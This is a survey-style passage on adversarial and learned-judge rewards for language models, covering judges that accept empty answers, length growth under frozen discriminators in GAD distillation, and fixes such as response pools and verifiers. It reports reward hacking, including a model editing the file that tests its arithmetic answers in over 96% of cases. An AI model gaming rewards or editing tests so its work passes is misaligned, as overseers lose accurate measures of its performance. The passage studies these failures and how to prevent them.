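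The judge had no general preference for brevity. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, overlooking the response. To test this, they gave the judge only the reference and the response, without the question. On school arithmetic, the share of empty test responses that Qwen2.5-72B accepted fell from 87.6% to zero. On a broader set of reasoning questions it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation accounts for at most some of the errors.

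Using a larger judge or having it reason first did not reliably prevent it from accepting empty responses. Averaged over five sets of questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted 66.8% of the empty test responses, while a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family accepted 12.6%. When the judges reasoned step by step and took a majority vote over five attempts, the larger one's rate fell to 50.9%, but the smaller one's rose to 40.4%.

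To repair the fault, Zhao and colleagues trained new judges on 180,000 labelled responses. Of these, 160,000 came from an existing data set. For the other 20,000, they had a language model write full solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it incorrect. The table shows how often three versions of the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the empty test responses.

| Judge | Average | Worst case |
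|---|---|---|
| No special training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the existing 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the 20,000 truncated solutions added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training as a judge accounted for most of the average improvement, and adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining errors. The truncated solutions did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with human graders was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. These tests used a fixed list of responses, which a judge can resist more easily than a policy that keeps searching for new errors in the judge throughout training.

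### Mistakes in the scorer and preferences in the data

The table compares these cases with similar ones from adversarial training.

| Output | What the scorer read | Retrained during the run | Had a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull replies in adversarial dialogue training | Conversation and reply | Yes | No |
| Evasive refusals | Conversation and reply | No | No |
| Similar captions from SeqGAN | Caption only | Yes | No |
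| Similar stories under a typical reward model | Prompt and story | Usually not | No |
| Empty answers under a model judge | Question and response | No | Yes |

The empty answers are most like the output of the spam rewriting system in *DANCin SEQ2SEQ*, which was also trained against a frozen scorer and collapsed into text with little meaning. *DANCin SEQ2SEQ* attributes that collapse to rewards that gave too little guidance. The model judge's rewards gave clear guidance in the wrong direction, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Adding truncated solutions to the judge's training data resembles one round of retraining a discriminator, except that the new examples came from another model instead of the policy that had exploited the error.

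The comparison with text GANs works less well for refusals and familiar wording. An ideal discriminator gives a low score to any phrase the generator overuses, however pleasant it sounds. But raters who compare two replies cannot see that the same phrase appears in thousands of others, so the reward they produce does not penalize the repetition.

As with long answers, retraining the reward model does not necessarily make it penalize stock phrases or empty short answers, because raters may choose them again. Bai and colleagues repeatedly collected new comparisons from their latest models and trained new reward models on them. In a controlled test of helpfulness, crowdworkers preferred the model trained with the newer comparisons to one trained on the same number of older ones. But reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less varied, which limits what the new comparisons can cover.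 The researchers partly offset this by collecting replies from several versions of the model at once.

The two kinds of problem therefore need different remedies. A judge that accepts an empty answer is making a factual error, which correctly labelled examples can reduce. A reward model that favours familiar wording may be predicting its raters' judgments accurately, in which case improving its accuracy would not remove the preference. Wang and colleagues add that replacing human raters with a language model makes the reward an approximation of that model's judgments, including its blind spots. *Constitutional AI* addressed evasive refusals by changing the judgments used for training, replacing human harmlessness labels with those of a language model applying written principles.

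## Discriminators as rewards for large language models

Since late 2025, several research groups have again trained language models against discriminators that keep learning. Unlike the frozen reward models of RLHF, a retrained discriminator can give a pattern a lower score once the language model overuses it. These systems also start from far better generators than the early text GANs did, so they are a new test of whether retraining prevents long, repetitive or evasive outputs.

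### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Companies often sell access to a model's text but not its token probabilities, so developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses by maximum likelihood. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a discriminator, in a method called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the reference text was its responses to 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The students were five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

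The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a new output layer that gives a single score, D, to a prompt and response. It trains with the same loss as an RLHF reward model, on pairs in which the teacher's response always counts as better than the student's. Both models first go through one epoch of warm-up, in which the student learns from the teacher's text by maximum likelihood. The student then writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The discriminator trains on the same responses, and the cycle repeats.

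GPT-4o compared the students' responses with its own, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. On LMSYS prompts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 before training, 49.2 after supervised distillation (maximum likelihood alone) and 50.8 with GAD. In almost all the human comparisons, GAD's responses won more than half the time and lost less than 30%.

### A frozen discriminator and a retrained one

Ye and colleagues also tried the method with a frozen discriminator. After the student's warm-up epoch, they trained a discriminator on its output for two epochs and then used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task better. When they kept retraining the discriminator, they saw no sign of it over thousands of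 steps.

The retrained discriminator prevented the extreme growth, but responses still became longer. The table shows average lengths in tokens on LMSYS test prompts, where the teacher averaged 329.

| Student | Before training | Supervised distillation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 334 | 329 | 372 |
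| Llama-3.1-8B | 329 | 320 | 395 |

After GAD training, all five students' responses grew by between 11% and 36% on LMSYS, the source of the training prompts. Ye and colleagues write that GAD "maintains the original model's length distribution", which is roughly true on two of the other three test sets. On the Vicuna questions, for example, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 502 tokens before training and 512 after. Across the four test sets, GAD's responses were longer on average than the teacher's in all 20 comparisons.

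The published lengths may also understate the growth during training, because for each experiment the researchers chose the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose response length was "within an acceptable range". The researchers told GPT-4o to consider the level of detail, so some of GAD's higher scores may reflect length.

A difference in average length does not explain why the frozen discriminator rewarded long text. In the Smart Reply experiment, generated replies were shorter than human ones, so length was a useful clue for telling them apart. Here, Qwen2.5-7B's average length was close to the teacher's both before training and after supervised distillation, so it was probably close after warm-up too.

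The teacher's and student's responses can have the same average length even if the teacher writes unusually long ones more often. Suppose the teacher writes 1,000 tokens or more for 3% of prompts and the student does so for 1%. Length alone then adds log 3, or about 1.1, to an ideal discriminator's score for such a response. A frozen discriminator would keep adding this amount even after all the student's responses were that long. The discriminator may instead have learned to reward something the teacher does more often, such as giving examples, and the student kept adding more of it. Ye and colleagues did not test either explanation. GRPO can lengthen responses by itself, but both runs used it, so it cannot alone explain the difference between them.

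### What a pairwise score measures

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that an ideal discriminator trained on pairs also measures the density ratio. For one prompt, let p be the teacher's probability for a response and q the student's. Take two possible responses, a and b, and write d for D(a) − D(b). Their contribution to the expected loss is

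p(a)q(b) log(1 + e^(−d)) + p(b)q(a) log(1 + e^d)

The first term covers cases where the teacher writes a and the student writes b, and the second covers the reverse. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^d = p(a)q(b) / (p(b)q(a)), or

D(a) − D(b) = log(p(a)/q(a)) − log(p(b)/q(b))

Scores equal to log(p/q), plus any per-prompt constant, satisfy this condition for every pair. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the constant doesn't affect the student.

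This result makes it less likely that a well-trained discriminator caused GAD's longer responses. The length identity implies that the student's errors usually lower the average score more in longer responses, so an ideal score would tend to push a weaker student towards responses shorter than the teacher's. Responses that grow longer than the teacher's suggest errors in the discriminator or a cause outside the reward, such as how GRPO averages over tokens.

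### Keeping old responses in the comparison

The ideal score depends on which student responses the discriminator trains on. GAD uses only the latest responses, so a fault that has become rare has little influence on training, even if the student could easily return to it. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that switches from a hallucinated answer to an unhelpful refusal.

The table adds hypothetical numbers to their example. It compares the ideal scores when the discriminator trains only on the student's current responses with the scores when half the student responses come from the earlier stage.

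| Response | Teacher | Student earlier | Student now | Score, current only | Score, half earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 90% | 40% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hallucinated answer | 5% | 50% | 10% | −0.69 | −1.79 |
| Refusal | 5% | 10% | 50% | −2.30 | −1.79 |

With only current responses, the student's average reward is −0.90. The hallucinated answer scores above that, so training makes it more likely again. With earlier responses included, the average is −0.75 and the hallucinated answer scores well below it, so training makes it rarer. The correct answer scores highest in both cases, but only the second discriminator discourages both faults.

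Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from its new responses. The pool covers about 16 training steps, so it can counter quick reversals but not the return of a pattern that disappeared hundreds of steps earlier.

Using old responses also makes the reward less accurate as a measure of the current student. In the researchers' example, the teacher gives the better of two responses 80% of the time and the current student gives it 20% of the time, so the ideal scores differ by 2.77. If earlier students gave each response half the time, adding their responses cuts the difference to 2.01. Ma and colleagues prove that old responses improve the reward estimate if they remove more error from random variation than they add by being out of date. They assume this condition and do not measure it directly.

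They tested the pool with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as students, four sets of prompts and three language models as judges. Average scores were 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's. All 24 comparisons favoured the pool, though they were not independent because they shared prompts and responses.

In one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool. Accuracy below 50% means the discriminator scored the student's response above the teacher's more often than not. This could happen when a student exploits an outdated reward, or by chance in a single batch. Ma and colleagues did not report response lengths or count refusals, so their results show steadier training and better scores, but not whether the pool reduced either fault.

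### Training without a discriminator

Continual retraining may not be necessary if the student does not search for high-scoring responses during training. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected one set of responses from each student before training. It paired these with the teacher's responses, briefly fine-tuned the student on the teacher's text, and then trained it with DPO to prefer the teacher's response in each pair. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, and trained ten times faster.

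This is consistent with the failure of the frozen discriminator. In that experiment, the student kept generating new text and learning from the scores, so it could move towards responses the discriminator had not been trained on. DPO generates no text during training. Park and colleagues found that it can still lengthen responses, but in these pairs the teacher's responses were close to the students' in average length, at least on LMSYS.

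### When all eight responses score alike

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) identified a mismatch between GAD's two training objectives. GRPO learns only from differences in score among the student's eight responses, but the discriminator's loss depends on how far the teacher's score exceeds each student score. For a fixed teacher score and a fixed average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student responses score the same. For example, if the teacher's response scores 2 and two student responses both score 0, the average loss is 0.13, but it rises to 0.18 if the student responses score 1 and −1.

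This result is compatible with Ma and colleagues' theorem. Across the whole data set, the loss is lowest when scores follow the density ratio, so responses that the teacher would be more likely to write should score higher. But a discriminator with limited training can lower its loss substantially by separating teacher responses from student responses, while learning little about which student responses are better.

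In a full GAD run with a 3-billion-parameter student, about 8.5% of groups had a reward spread less than 15% as large as the spread across all responses at that step. This share hardly changed during training. This is a partial form of reward saturation. GRPO divides by each group's own spread, so it can turn small, perhaps random, score differences in these groups into large updates.

Cui and colleagues added a loss term that pushes each group's scores towards a fixed, bell-shaped distribution. The share of nearly flat groups fell below 2%, and in every remaining one the student had written the same response eight times. These groups made up 1.3% of the total in the first 500 steps and 1.9% in the last 500. Their share measures repetition directly, but identical responses may be appropriate when a question has one short answer.

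### A discriminator combined with a verifier

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used a discriminator alongside a verifier, a program or model that checks whether a response succeeds at the task. If a response passes, its reward is the discriminator's estimated probability that it came from the demonstrations; otherwise, its reward is zero. An empty answer therefore receives no reward, however natural it looks, unless the verifier wrongly accepts it.

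One of their experiments showed that retraining the discriminator can itself make length unstable. The generator wrote stories from Reddit prompts, and the discriminator, a language model, compared each story with a human one. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the generator's story lengths swung widely during training. Overshooting could explain the swings, since a retrained discriminator favours short stories once the generator writes too many long ones.

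The swings became smaller when the discriminator read only another language model's summary of each story's plot, style and tone. The verifier's scores also rose. However, a discriminator that reads only a summary cannot directly penalise a story for being too long.

Damani and colleagues made three other changes to stabilise training:

- The discriminator trained only on generated responses that had passed the verifier, so it could not do well just by recognising failed attempts.
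- Half of these responses came from recent steps and half from a random sample of all earlier steps, which reaches much further back than Ma and colleagues' pool.
- Discriminator updates stopped whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reached 80%, to keep it from becoming too strong for the generator to learn from.

The discriminator made the stories more varied. When the researchers trained only on the verifier's reward, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. Adding the discriminator made the mix of stories closer to that of human stories. Their win rate against human stories still rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate with the verifier alone.

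Supervised fine-tuning on human stories caused a different problem, in which the model's stories got stuck in repetitive loops. Training that model further with only the discriminator's reward kept its stories close to the human mix of styles and slightly improved their win rate. The loops therefore came from supervised fine-tuning rather than from the discriminator's reward.

A third experiment used arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. When the test result was the only reward, the model cheated in more than 96% of cases. When the discriminator was added, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise the edited tests once they became common.

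Their explanation fits the general account of overused outputs, but an ideal discriminator would not have eliminated the cheating. About 10% of the demonstrations also contained edited tests, so once the model edited tests less often than that, an ideal discriminator would have scored edited tests as more typical of the demonstrations than of the model. The model's final rate was about 1%, so the discriminator's departure from the ideal seems to have helped.

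### Collapse when every token has a score

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a discriminator on worked solutions and used its scores to improve a model's reasoning. They compared discriminators that scored only the final token, every fifteenth token or every token. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems that each resulting model solved.

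| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Final token | Every 15 tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

Fanconi and colleagues warn that dense rewards are more prone to "adversarial mode collapse" and can rise without accuracy improving. They attribute this to the discriminator's errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. The effect was severe for one model on these problems and almost absent for another. A fall in accuracy does not show that the model was repeating itself.

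The program averaged the scores over each solution and used the average to update every token, so the rewards did not favour longer solutions simply for having more tokens. With dense rewards, the average includes scores for the opening words, when the discriminator has little evidence about whether the solution will be correct. In the final-token version, every token receives a score based on the whole solution. However, Semeniuta and colleagues' results with SeqGAN showed that scoring every token does not always cause collapse.

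Another experiment, with a smaller Qwen model, shows that a discriminator can reward how a solution looks. When the researchers labelled every expert solution as good and every generated one as bad, the model solved 31% of the problems. When they also labelled a generated solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's, accuracy rose to 56%, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. The correlation reached 0.54 when they also trained the discriminator to reject expert solutions with inserted errors.

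### Copying the source text

In *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce new arguments with labelled claims and evidence. The generator received a human-written example and wrote three variations. The discriminator received all four in random order and estimated which was the human-written one. The generator received a higher reward when the discriminator gave the human-written example a lower probability.

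In early runs, the generator sometimes changed the human example only slightly or reused its wording. Copying works against this discriminator because no discriminator can tell a text from an exact copy of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty when a variation was too similar to its source. They did not report how often the generator copied before adversarial training, so some of the copying may predate it.

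They found no obvious collapse over three rounds of training with the penalty. On medical abstracts, the discriminator's accuracy fell from 80% to 63% after one generator update, then recovered to 86% with retraining. The generator's entropy fell slowly, from 0.26 to 0.24 on the abstracts and from 0.26 to 0.22 on public comments about debt collection rules. The generator's output had a wider spread of argument structures than the original data.

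Retraining the discriminator also made the generated examples more useful. A system trained on the student essays and the generated examples scored 75.9 at identifying arguments, compared with 72.6 when the researchers did not retrain the discriminator between rounds. Without the similarity penalty, it scored 74.2. Three rounds are too few to rule out a later collapse, especially because entropy was still falling.
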